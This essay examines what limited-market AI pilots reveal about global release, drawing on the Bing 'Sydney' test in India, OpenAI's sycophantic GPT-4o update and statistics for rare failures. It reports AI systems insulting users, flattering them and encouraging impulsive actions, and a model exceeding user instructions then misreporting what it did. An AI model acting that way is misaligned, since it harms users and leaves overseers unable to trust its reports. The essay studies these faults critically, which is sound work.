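# What Limited-Market AI Pilots Can and Cannot Show About Global Deployment

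## What a limited-market pilot is and what it is asked to prove

A limited-market pilot is the release of an AI product to real users in one or a few countries before it is released elsewhere. It is one form of staged rollout, a release that widens in steps by country, share of users, or access tier (such as subscription price level). The pilot market is the country where a company tries the product first, and a target market is any country to which someone wants to apply the result. Such pilots are now common for AI agents, which are programs that act on a user's behalf by filling in forms, making purchases or telephoning a business. When a pilot passes without visible trouble, people tend to take it as evidence that the product is safe to release more widely. That conclusion depends on several separate assumptions that companies rarely state. Drug regulators have long faced the same problem,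 because a trial in one region often has to inform a decision in another.

A pilot can be worth running even if it proves nothing about other countries. If the product has a serious fault, it will affect fewer people, and the company can withdraw the product at less cost. The company has to infer from one population to another only if it uses the pilot as evidence about other countries.

### Other kinds of small release

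In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to two versions of a product at the same time and compares the results. In a canary release, engineers send a small random share of traffic, perhaps one per cent, to a new version and watch for errors before they raise the share. Both methods rely on random assignment. If the new version serves a random one per cent of users well, it should serve the other 99 per cent about equally well, apart from sampling error and any effects of scale, because the two groups differ only by chance.

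There is no comparable link between a pilot in India and a launch in Brazil. The two countries differ in language, income, phones, law and habits, and a company choosing between them can't change one of these while holding the others fixed. An A/B test inside the pilot market gives a sound comparison for that market, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about how the product will do in the next country.

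Under restricted access, the company screens applicants, such as security researchers, and admits those it trusts, usually because misuse of the product would be dangerous. Screening excludes many of the careless and hostile users whom a general release will reach. In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator agrees the limits of a trial with the company, supervises it, and may relax a rule while it lasts. *Grow as you learn*, guidance from New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation for regulators who want to use AI in their own work, compares an AI pilot to a sandbox and says both need clear limits, active monitoring and a real willingness to stop. It also advises designing pilots to produce learning, not merely to demonstrate success. A company that launches in two countries may do all of this, but such a launch doesn't require it.

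Actual launches often mix these types. Google's Call for Me, a feature in which its Gemini model makes a phone call and speaks for the user, began on 24 September 2026 as an early preview. Oberoi (2026) reports in *Google's new Call for Me feature does exactly what it sounds like* that users had to live in the United States, pay for Gemini, own a Pixel 11 phone and have joined the public beta of Google's phone app. The launch therefore combined limits by country, price and device with self-selection.

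### How companies choose the first countries

Three launches from the last weeks of 2026 give a fair idea of current practice.

On 3 December Google extended auto browse, a tool that lets Gemini do multi-step tasks on websites in the Chrome browser, to subscribers of its cheaper AI Plus plan, but only in the United States and India. Google sells that plan in more than 160 countries and territories (McNeal, 2026, *Chrome's auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*). Jacob Bank, a Google vice-president of product, announced the extension on social media. In the post, he gave no reason for the choice of countries and invited users to get in touch if they ran into problems.

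Gemini Tasks, a mode in which the Gemini chatbot books travel, buys things and calls businesses, expanded much faster. It went first to a group of select testers in May, then to American subscribers to the AI Ultra plan, and then became available for free on a new model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, according to *Google widens Gemini Tasks access on its new Hydrogen model* (Technopolis News, 2026). *Put Gemini to work for you* (Woodward, 2026) announced the free version on 17 November for Australia, Canada, India, Japan, Korea and the United States. About two weeks later, Google added 184 more markets and credited the expansion to new Gemini models, according to *Gemini Tasks is now going global, but Europe has to wait* (Simons, 2026). If anyone treated the free release in six countries as a trial for the rest of the world, that trial lasted about two weeks.

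OpenAI staged the release of its Dots assistant mainly by price. Dots can browse, send emails and make purchases without waiting for an instruction each time. From September, only subscribers to the $100-a-month Pro plan could use it. On 2 December, OpenAI opened it to the $20 Plus plan and, for the first time, to the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*).

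The known reasons for these limits have little to do with safety testing. Cost explains much of the Dots rollout. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that the feature needed a great deal of computing power. Ortiz attributes its late arrival in Europe to the time regulatory approvals took. Europe is also missing from the 184 new markets for Gemini Tasks. Simons suspects privacy rules are the reason, but Google said only that it hoped to reach Europe next.

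Language and revenue matter too, most visibly in advertising. In December 2025 Google extended the adverts in its AI search summaries to 11 more countries, all as English-language markets. It did so without a formal announcement, and advertisers learned of the change from an edited help page, according to PPC Land's *google quietly expands ai overview ads to 11 countries without fanfare*. In October 2026 Google announced adverts for AI Mode, its conversational search, in ten more countries including India, Kenya and Nigeria. Osmundson (2026), in *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode To 10+ Countries, Adds Multiturn Ads*, notes that this expansion was also in English. Sood (2026), in *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*, connects it with slower growth in Google's core advertising business.

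Few companies announce such launches as safety tests. Call for Me comes closest, since Google said it was starting small to get the experience right. Altman also told Ortiz that a limited rollout would help OpenAI learn how people use Dots. Both remarks are about improving the product, which is compatible with looking for dangerous faults but much vaguer. A launch that nobody designed as a test can still produce evidence, but usually nobody has said in advance which result would count as a failure and who would then stop the rollout.

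### Three levels of deployment behaviour

Deployment behaviour is what a released system does in use. "It was safe" can refer to any of its three levels: the system's outputs, how people use those outputs, and the harm or benefit that follows.

One job Google suggests for Call for Me is rescheduling an appointment. Suppose the appointment is at a clinic, and the agent reports the wrong day to the user in one call out of 200. The output is what the agent says on the phone and what it then reports to the user. The use is what the user does with the report. Some users check it against the live transcript or a text message from the clinic, and others just put it in their calendar. The harm is a missed appointment, with a fee or a delay in treatment.

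If the agent makes this mistake in one of every 200 calls in both the pilot market and the target market, the harm can still differ. Suppose clinics in the pilot market send text reminders, and nine in ten users catch the error, while clinics in the target market send none, and only half of users catch it. Users then miss appointments in one of every 2,000 calls in the pilot market (1/200 × 1/10) and one of every 400 in the target market (1/200 × 1/2). The harm is five times as frequent in the target market, although the agent's outputs are identical. If a missed appointment also means waiting six months in the target market but only a week in the pilot market, the gap in suffering is even wider. These figures are invented but plausible.

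A company that carefully checks outputs in the pilot market learns something about the first step in the chain of events from outputs to complaints. If it counts complaints, it learns something about the end of that chain, but only for places where clinics send reminders.

### Internal validity, external validity and effect modifiers

In experimental research, a product's effect is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. A study has internal validity if its result is correct for the people and setting studied. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether the agent or a public holiday caused a rise in missed appointments during a pilot. Even if missed appointments stay level, the agent's errors may have cancelled out an improvement that would have happened without it.

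External validity concerns whether the result holds for other people, settings or versions of the system. An effect modifier is a feature of people or setting that changes the size or direction of an effect. The clinic's text message is an effect modifier because the same agent does less harm where clinics send the message than where they do not. A difference between two countries matters for the inference only if it modifies the effect. People in the two countries may prefer different music, for example, but this is presumably irrelevant to a feature that reschedules appointments. It is hard to know in advance which differences are irrelevant.

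*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes standards for experiments that measure how access to AI affects people's performance. It describes both kinds of validity as especially hard to achieve in AI research. Models change during a study, which makes it harder to tell what caused the result, so the paper advises researchers to hold the model version fixed. It also says that a single study is evidence about one specific configuration of model, task and users, not about the effects of AI in general.

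Companies seldom keep a product fixed during a commercial pilot. While Pro subscribers were trying Dots, OpenAI began to route tasks from its largest model, GPT-6 Astra, to cheaper ones, and in November it released two more models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. It had good reasons, and Forlini reports that greater efficiency made the wider release affordable. But the assistant that Plus subscribers received in December was slightly different from the one Pro subscribers had tried in October.

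### The inference and its five premises

At a briefing before the December release, OpenAI described its Pro subscribers as power users and eager early adopters. It said that work with them had made Dots more reliable, and that it now believed the product could scale to the needs of Plus subscribers. This claim is about reliability and price tiers, but people argue the same way about countries when they say that a product was safe in one, so it will be safe in another. The argument needs at least five premises.

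1. **The pilot would have shown the fault, and someone would have acted.** An absence of complaints is informative only if the fault is of a kind that users notice and report, and if the reports reach somebody with the power to delay the launch. Complaints from India about Microsoft's Bing chatbot, for example, preceded its wider launch in 2023.
2. **There was enough use to show rare faults.** A fault that strikes one user in a million will probably not appear among ten thousand. Eligibility is a poor guide here, because a feature that is open to millions may have few regular users in its first fortnight.
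3. **The differences between the users of the two markets are known, and someone can adjust for them.** Early users are seldom typical even of their own country. When Google brought a tool that operates food and ride apps to the United Kingdom, India and Japan in November 2026, it admitted only adults with a Pixel 10, a Pixel 11 or a Galaxy S26, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps for people*.
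4. **The model behaves alike across languages.** A pilot in a country with many languages may still run in one. In August 2025 AI Mode went from the United States, the United Kingdom and India to 180 countries, and it was still in English only, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Now In 180 Countries & Gains Agentic Features* (2025) records. Success in those 180 countries would therefore have left open how it behaves in Hindi.
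5. **The product and its surroundings are the same, and full scale adds nothing new.** Even the six countries that first had Gemini Tasks free of charge did not all have the same product. American users also received card payments and, in all but five states, AI calls to businesses, as Rijo (2026), in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*, reports. As for scale, a restaurant that takes one call a week from an AI agent is in a different position from one that takes fifty a day.

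The premises about detection and the amount of use support the claim that "it was safe there", and those about users, languages and surroundings support the step from that claim to "it will be safe here". A critic can therefore doubt that anyone knows how the pilot went, or accept that it went well and still reject the conclusion.

All five premises have to hold, which makes the argument weaker than it seems. If each premise independently has a 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 per cent. This figure only illustrates how modest doubts add up, because in practice the premises are not independent (a country with different users often has a different language as well) and each can be partly true. If a premise is false, the pilot gives less reason to think the product is safe in the target market, but this does not show that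 the product is dangerous there. The reassurance then has to come from other evidence, such as tests in the relevant language or a second pilot.

### The people in the pilot

Whether a pilot is good evidence is a separate question from whether it is fair to the people in it. All five premises could be true of a pilot that placed its risks on people who never agreed to bear them, and a fair pilot could still be poor evidence. The two aims are also in some tension, because a pilot that includes only willing enthusiasts is easier to justify but harder to generalise from.

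India is on every list above of first or early countries for a Google product, except the one for Call for Me. Whether early access benefits or burdens a country depends on how the product turns out, which nobody knows at the time of the pilot. Exclusion has disadvantages too. Writing for an African readership in *Google expands AI features to more Android phones*, Williams (2026) remarks that Google's November announcement named no African country.

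Consent varies just as much. Users of Call for Me had joined a beta programme, so they had some notice that the software was unfinished. An AI Plus subscriber in India who found auto browse in the browser had only bought a subscription. That is weaker agreement than joining a beta, and well short of the informed consent that the European Union's AI Act requires for some real-world tests. A receptionist who answers a call from Gemini hasn't agreed to anything beforehand. Gemini introduces itself as an AI assistant when a person comes on the line, but the business can decline to take part only by hanging up.

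## Faults a pilot reveals and faults it misses

A pilot that reveals no faults is reassuring only about the faults it would have revealed. Companies that release early argue that real use exposes many faults, including some that no earlier test would find. "You can't build the perfect product in a lab," Yusuf Mehdi, the Microsoft vice-president in charge of consumer marketing, told Axios in February 2023. He believed that a company has to get the product out and test it with people. OpenAI calls its version of this approach iterative deployment, in which it releases a model, watches what people do with it, corrects it and releases it again. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its tests before launch would not catch everything, and that real use helps it notice subtle problems such as a change in tone.

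A pilot can reveal faults that earlier testing missed, because testers mostly look for faults they have already thought of, while users make requests that nobody anticipated. Uses also change over time. By the spring of 2025, OpenAI had realised that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. Testers in 2024 were unlikely to write a careful test for a use that was still uncommon.

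The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), quotes Mehdi's remark and disagrees with it. The Center wants companies to keep products in the lab until they have fully tested them and made them safe. If Mehdi is right that some faults appear only in use, no company could meet that standard. The critics have a stronger case on severe harms that a company can name in advance. For example, a company can test whether a model helps people build biological weapons without releasing it. OpenAI takes roughly this approach, testing for such dangers before launch and relying on real use to find subtler faults. Microsoft has moved towards the critics' position since 2023. In *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December, it asks for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before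 release.

### What one fault proves and what silence proves

A single fault that engineers can reproduce is enough to show that the system can fail in that way. A fault found by one user in India can therefore matter for a launch in Canada, provided that the same system runs in both places. But no number of conversations without the fault can prove that the system never fails in that way, because a later conversation could still trigger it.

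Engineers have to reproduce a reported fault because the user may have forged a screenshot or asked the chatbot to play a rude character. This can take several attempts, since chatbots choose their words partly at random. The result applies only to the same system, meaning the same model with the same hidden instructions, settings and filters, so a company that has changed any of these has to try the conversation again. Reproducing a fault shows only that it can happen. How often it happens and how much harm it does can vary between markets.

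Silence has many possible explanations. Perhaps there is no fault, or it is so rare that nobody met it. Perhaps people met it and shrugged, or complained somewhere that the developers never look. Suppose that 200 users in a pilot get abusive replies, that one in 50 of them complains, and that support staff pass on one complaint in ten. Four people complain, and there is about a two-in-three chance that the engineers hear from none of them. Silence is then only slightly less likely with the fault than without it, so it is hardly evidence at all. (Even with perfect reporting, a clean record rules out only faults above a certain frequency, which depends on the amount of use.)

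### The Bing chatbot in India

Microsoft ran a long pilot of this kind and drew the wrong conclusion from it. The company told Semafor in February 2023 that it had begun testing a chat feature based on "earlier models" in India in late 2020. The chatbot was code-named Sydney. Microsoft also tested it in Indonesia, according to Ben Schmidt, a vice-president at the data-mapping firm Nomic, who later drew attention to the complaints from India.

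On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a user named Deepa Gupta posted on Microsoft's public support forum that the chatbot "Sidney" was misbehaving. According to *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023), the chatbot had turned rude after Gupta compared it to a robot called Sofia. When Gupta mentioned reporting it, the chatbot replied that nobody would listen and said, "You are irrelevant and doomed." *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) quotes another reply, in which the chatbot called itself "perfect and superior" and said that it did not learn from feedback.

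Gupta had provoked the chatbot to some extent. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* describes Gupta swearing at it and threatening to expose its behaviour. The exchange is therefore a poor guide to how the chatbot would have treated a polite user. But it was a fair warning about the launch, because a general release brings in plenty of impolite users.

Others added to the thread, including one person who wrote that Microsoft should either remove the bot or fix it completely. Futurism describes an exchange dated 5 December in which the chatbot insisted that Parag Agrawal still ran Twitter and accused a user of spreading disinformation for saying that Elon Musk now owned it. The Microsoft representative who replied on the forum wasn't sure what the complaint was about and asked whether it concerned Bing.

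Neither Mollman nor Futurism could confirm that the transcripts were genuine. The forum has since gone offline, although an archived copy survives, as Willison noted in July 2025. There is still good reason to believe the thread. According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have known about Bing Chat's unhinged responses months ago*, the edit history showed that nobody had revised the original question or the replies since they were posted. A forger would have had to guess the code name and the style of the later outbursts more than two months before the public saw either.

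Microsoft launched the new Bing on 7 February 2023 for selected users in more than 169 countries, according to ForkLog. Within days, users were publishing hostile and strange conversations. In the best known, the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its name was Sydney and that it loved him. Microsoft meanwhile reported that 71 per cent of users rated the AI answers positively. These reports could both be true, because most people asked a search question and left once they had an answer.

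Microsoft explained that very long chats could confuse the model. According to TweakTown's *Microsoft tells us why its Bing chatbot went off the rails*, the company described the fault as a "non-trivial scenario that requires a lot of prompting", which most users would never reach. It soon limited conversations to five turns. Microsoft also described "social entertainment", apparently meaning attempts to draw out provocative replies, as a new use of the chatbot. Digital Trends pointed out that the November thread suggests otherwise. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". He may have been right about the lab, but people in India had apparently discovered them outside it three months earlier.

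The clearest example of a pilot that only appeared free of complaints comes from Microsoft. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive responsible for advertising and web services, tweeted that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type", but later conceded that the team's analysis seemed to have overlooked a few complaints.

### Who approved the test, and which model did users meet?

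OpenAI supplies models to Microsoft, and the two companies share a Deployment Safety Board that reviews powerful models before their first release. Microsoft says the companies established the board's procedures in 2021 and have applied them to several models, including GPT-4. The dispute is whether real users in India used GPT-4 before the board reviewed it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said in a New York Times story in June 2024 that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022. He said some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which was still unreleased, and he had heard that Microsoft lacked the safety board's approval. By his account, the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop the wider release. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied that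 the tests in India had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, with the approval of a predecessor to the board.

Later reporting supports Kokotajlo on the main point. The Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey wrote in a book on OpenAI that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint committee's approval, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had not told the company's directors. This account comes from *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a published excerpt. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described the episode in The New Yorker in April 2026. In a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*, an employee takes the director Tasha McCauley aside after a board meeting and asks about "the breach" in India. Altman had spent hours briefing the directors without mentioning it. Jacob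 Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the reporters it was "kind of completely ignored".

Microsoft has since reversed Shaw's denial and confirmed that it tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. That confirmation concerns the model. The claims that the test lacked clearance, and that OpenAI had advised against it, come from the journalists' sources and from former employees. (Whether Microsoft wronged the users by not telling them is a separate question.)

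None of this shows which model Gupta used. It could have been GPT-4, because Microsoft has written that OpenAI shared its next-generation model in the summer of 2022, several months before the complaint. It could also have been an older model, since the test in India had been running for two years and Microsoft at first mentioned only earlier models. The chatbot's mistake about Twitter doesn't identify the model either, because Musk had bought the company only in late October and even a brand-new model could have missed the news.

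If Gupta was using the model that Microsoft launched in February, the pilot had exposed the same fault that embarrassed the company, and engineers could have reproduced it before the launch. If Gupta was using an older model, the complaint proved nothing about the newer one. It was still a good reason to test the launch version, because the old chatbot was a direct precursor and did much the same job. Someone at Microsoft could have run that test in an afternoon by sending the launch version rude messages.

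### Where the warning was lost

A complaint can delay a launch only if it reaches someone who can stop the release and that person acts on it. Users in India did their part by recognising the fault and publicly posting long quotations that showed it.

According to Parakhin, the warning never reached the people running the product. The forum thread supports this, since the one employee who visibly dealt with the complaint didn't seem to know that the chatbot existed. According to Kokotajlo, reports of strange behaviour did reach the safety board, which let the release go ahead. Both accounts could be true, because the product team and the board were different people and may have relied on different reports. But they describe different failures, and reading the forum could fix only the one Parakhin describes.

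OpenAI may also have warned Microsoft about building the early model into Bing. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Digital Trends relayed in *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses*, OpenAI mentioned inaccurate or bizarre replies. If so, Microsoft didn't depend on an obscure forum for the information.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In 2025 OpenAI ran a more professional test than the one in the Bing case, but it also failed. On 24 and 25 April the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI recognised that this could be a safety problem, particularly for users' mental health.

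The sycophancy came from training. OpenAI improves its models with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, the company added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to give a thumbs-up to responses that agree with them. OpenAI now believes that this reward and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.

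Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, safety checks and an A/B test with a small number of users, and had experts talk to the model at length. The evaluations generally looked good. The safety checks that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, and none of the deployment checks measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't call it sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style.

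OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and vague unease among its staff. It went with the numbers, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Early use had made the problem clear by Sunday 27 April. The company changed the model's hidden instructions that night, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI ran the A/B test on its own users, in the same app and shortly before the launch, so the test had none of the weaknesses of a pilot in a single country. But a sycophantic model pleases people, at least for a while, so the fault probably improved the ratings that OpenAI was using to look for faults. Using thumbs-up ratings in both training and testing made this worse, because the test measured the same approval that training had rewarded. The positive ratings from 71 per cent of Bing's users had a similar limitation, although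 Bing's fault was probably too rare to change the figure much.

The full release exposed the problem within three days, when months of internal work had not. Defenders of iterative deployment can fairly cite this as evidence for the value of real use, and OpenAI draws partly the same lesson. But the small trial that was supposed to protect everyone else had given a favourable result, and OpenAI saw the fault only after the update had gone out to its users in general.

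### Missing, unread and overruled signals

A pilot can fail to stop a bad launch because its data doesn't reveal the fault, because nobody reads the data that reveals it, or because someone reads that data and launches anyway. All three happened in the two cases, and they need largely different remedies.

OpenAI's ratings contained no usable signal of sycophancy, and adding users would not have supplied one. An A/B test with ten times as many people would have measured their liking for flattery more precisely. OpenAI lacked a direct measure of sycophancy, such as how often the model endorses a bad plan when a user is keen on it. But somebody has to think of a fault before they can write a measure for it, and the main attraction of real use is that it reveals faults nobody thought of. Open-ended reports from users can catch some of the faults that such measures miss. OpenAI has since said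 that it will sometimes add an opt-in "alpha" phase before launch, in which interested users give it direct feedback.

Microsoft had open-ended reports and apparently didn't read them. The remedy is routine and fairly inexpensive. Support staff need to know that the test exists, the product needs an obvious way to report a bad conversation, and someone has to read the reports, in whatever languages people write them, rather than just count ratings. A larger pilot might have helped a little in this case, because many complaints are harder to miss than one thread.

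Overruled warnings are the hardest to deal with, because the people who overrule them often have reasons. Experts probably feel uneasy about many updates that turn out to be harmless, and a company that stopped for every bad feeling would release very little. OpenAI has still committed to blocking launches based on such judgements, even when the A/B tests look good. A more modest rule would have been enough in April 2025. OpenAI could have delayed the update for a few days to find out what was bothering the testers and write a test for it.

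Giving a board the power to block releases is not sufficient either, because reviewers can stop only the releases they hear about. In May 2026, a recorded deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, was shown at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board, according to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026). The Piedmont Exedra reported that McCauley testified to having had "real doubts" about whether the directors could trust what Altman told them. Neither account of the testimony mentions India, but both concern the same weakness that the reports from India describe.

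In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, as Kapoor (2026) reports in *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Release After Safety Concerns*. Tests had found that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to report accurately what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). A pilot would have been a poor way to find those inaccurate reports, because a user who reads that a task went as requested usually has no reason to check or complain.

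## Rare failures and forecasts for larger numbers of users

Even if a pilot had none of the weaknesses of Microsoft's test in India, and engineers received a report of every fault that users met, it might still miss one that would harm thousands of people after a wider release. A million conversations may be too few for such a fault to appear. According to *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), so many people use language models that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent afterwards.

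Two simplifications help isolate what can be learned from the number of users alone, though both can make a pilot look more informative than it is. The first is to assume that people in the target market make the same kinds of request, in the same proportions, as people in the pilot. Adjusting the result for any difference is a harder problem. The second is to ignore harms that arise only because many people use a product at once, such as a flood of AI calls to one restaurant.

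### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that a conversation contains a particular failure. Suppose also that conversations are independent, so that a failure in one makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely. One conversation is then clean with probability 1 − p, and n conversations are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would produce such a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value they can't rule out is the solution of

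(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" for doctors in 1983, in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues restated it in 1995, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, because surgeons were claiming to have had no deaths, or even no complications, in their series of keyhole operations.

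After a million clean conversations, the upper bound is three failures per million. If the wider release brings a billion conversations, the pilot is still compatible with 3,000 failures. A clean pilot of n conversations is compatible with up to 3N/n failures in a release of N, so the bound depends on the size of the pilot relative to the release. To lower it to a single failure in a billion conversations, the company would need three billion clean ones, three times as many as in the release itself. A much smaller pilot is enough to bound common failures, since 300 clean conversations put the upper bound at one in 100.

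Treating the bound as an estimate can be badly misleading. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, revisit an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. None of the 167 patients given a new contrast agent, a substance used in medical imaging, had a serious reaction. The rule of three allows a risk of up to 1.8 per cent. But the old agent caused such reactions in only 15 patients out of 10,000, and there is no particular reason to think the new one is twelve times as dangerous. Winkler and colleagues therefore start from the old agent's rate, assume a 95 per cent probability that the new agent's rate is below 0.75 per cent, and update on the 167 patients. Their best estimate is then 0.022 per cent, with a 5 per cent chance that the risk exceeds 0.11 per cent.

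A company that knows how often the previous model failed can reason in the same way about a new one. This is sensible for faults that the previous model had, but it can falsely reassure the company about new faults.

The upper bound is not always the cautious choice, either. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder in a screening programme that had given about 13,000 correct negatives. Her estimated chance of having the disorder was 1.8 per cent using the rule-of-three bound as the false-alarm rate, but 5.3 per cent using the best estimate of that rate. Assuming more false alarms made the disorder look less likely. A company that assumes the worst about false alarms from its own fault detector will likewise take real warnings too lightly.

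### Why a million conversations may count for fewer

A million conversations usually come from fewer than a million people, perhaps 50,000 who had 20 each. Someone who likes to provoke chatbots will probably do it more than once, and someone whose phone garbles the agent's messages will have the problem every time. The twentieth conversation with the same person therefore adds less information than the first with somebody new.

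The usual correction divides the number of conversations by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of conversations per person. The correlation ρ measures how alike one person's conversations are, from 0 (no more alike than those of strangers) to 1 (either all of them fail or none do). With m = 20 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The million conversations then provide about as much information as 345,000 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 3 to about 8.7 failures per million, or 8,700 in a billion.

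Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this correction to safety tests but warns that it is only rough when a test finds no failures. A beta-binomial model, in which each user has their own failure rate, is sounder. With the same ρ of 0.1, it gives a bound of about 5.5 per million, so the design effect is too pessimistic here, although ignoring repeat users is still too optimistic. The larger difficulty is that nobody can measure ρ for a failure that hasn't happened yet, so a company has to borrow a value from similar failures. In the worst case, where ρ is 1, the effective sample size is only the 50,000 users and the bound is 60 per million.

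Kaur gives an example of how easily the count goes wrong. The model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful ones. Because users receive individual responses, the relevant rate is per response, and nobody can calculate it from the published figures.

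The number n should also count only the conversations in which the failure could have occurred. If the agent paid for something in 10,000 of the million conversations, n is 10,000 for payment errors, and the bound is three errors in 10,000 payments.

Missed reports weaken the forecast even more. At the reporting rates in the earlier example of abusive replies, engineers hear of only one failure in 500, so a million conversations without a report provide only as much evidence as 2,000 checked conversations. The upper bound becomes 1.5 failures per thousand conversations, or 1.5 million per billion. A company in this position would learn far more from having someone read 20,000 randomly chosen conversations than from doubling the number of users.

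### How far a clean record can move belief

An upper bound leaves open how much a clean record should change anyone's mind. Kaur answers this by comparing two hypotheses, one in which the model fails at an unsafe rate p_u and one in which it fails at an acceptable rate p_s. By Bayes' rule, a clean record of n trials multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by

Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean record if the model is unsafe, divided by the probability of the same record if the model is acceptable. A ratio near 1 means the record provides almost no evidence about whether the model is unsafe.

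Kaur considers a clean record on 520 prompts, the size of a widely used set of harmful requests called AdvBench, with an acceptable rate that is half the unsafe one. If the unsafe rate is 1 per cent, Λ₀ is about 0.07, and a person who began at 50:50 should put the chance that the model is unsafe at 7 per cent. If the unsafe rate is 0.1 per cent, Λ₀ is 0.77, and the same person should still put the chance at 44 per cent. The clean record provides 3.78 bits of evidence in the first case and 0.375 in the second, where each bit halves the odds that the model is unsafe.

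The result doesn't depend much on using half the unsafe rate as the alternative, although this is a demanding comparison because the two hypotheses are so alike. Even if the alternative to a 0.1 per cent failure rate is a model that never fails, 520 clean prompts only lower the probability of the 0.1 per cent rate from 50 to 37 per cent.

Kaur's figures for the number of clean trials needed, again with an acceptable rate of half the unsafe one, show how quickly the burden grows:

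| Unsafe failure rate | To halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Which column matters depends on the stakes. A regulator who starts at even odds that the system is unsafe, and who thinks an unsafe release would be 100 times as harmful as a needless delay, should want those odds to fall a hundredfold. A pilot with a million independent, clean conversations meets that standard for a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, but it doesn't halve the odds for a failure that occurs once in a million.

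Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that a result can move belief on a given testing budget. With 100,000 trials, a clean record cannot halve the odds that a model has a particular failure rate if that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. A company can get past this ceiling with tests that better separate safe models from unsafe ones. Suppose a team of expert attackers would break an unsafe model nine times in ten but an acceptable model only once in ten. One failed attempt by that team would provide about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts at a failure rate of one in 1,000. These success rates are illustrative, and a company would have to measure them, for example on a model that it knows to be unsafe. The comparison still shows why a pilot, in which most users are doing ordinary things such as booking a table, is an inefficient way to look for rare and severe faults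 that somebody can already name.

### Forecasting from near misses

The rule of three gives every conversation without a failure the same weight, although some came much closer to failure than others. A request that the model refused once might get a harmful answer one time in a thousand. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses such near misses to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test of limited size.

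They first measure each request's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They can send the same request hundreds of times and count how often the behaviour appears. For one exact sentence, they can instead calculate its probability from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word, which takes far less computation.

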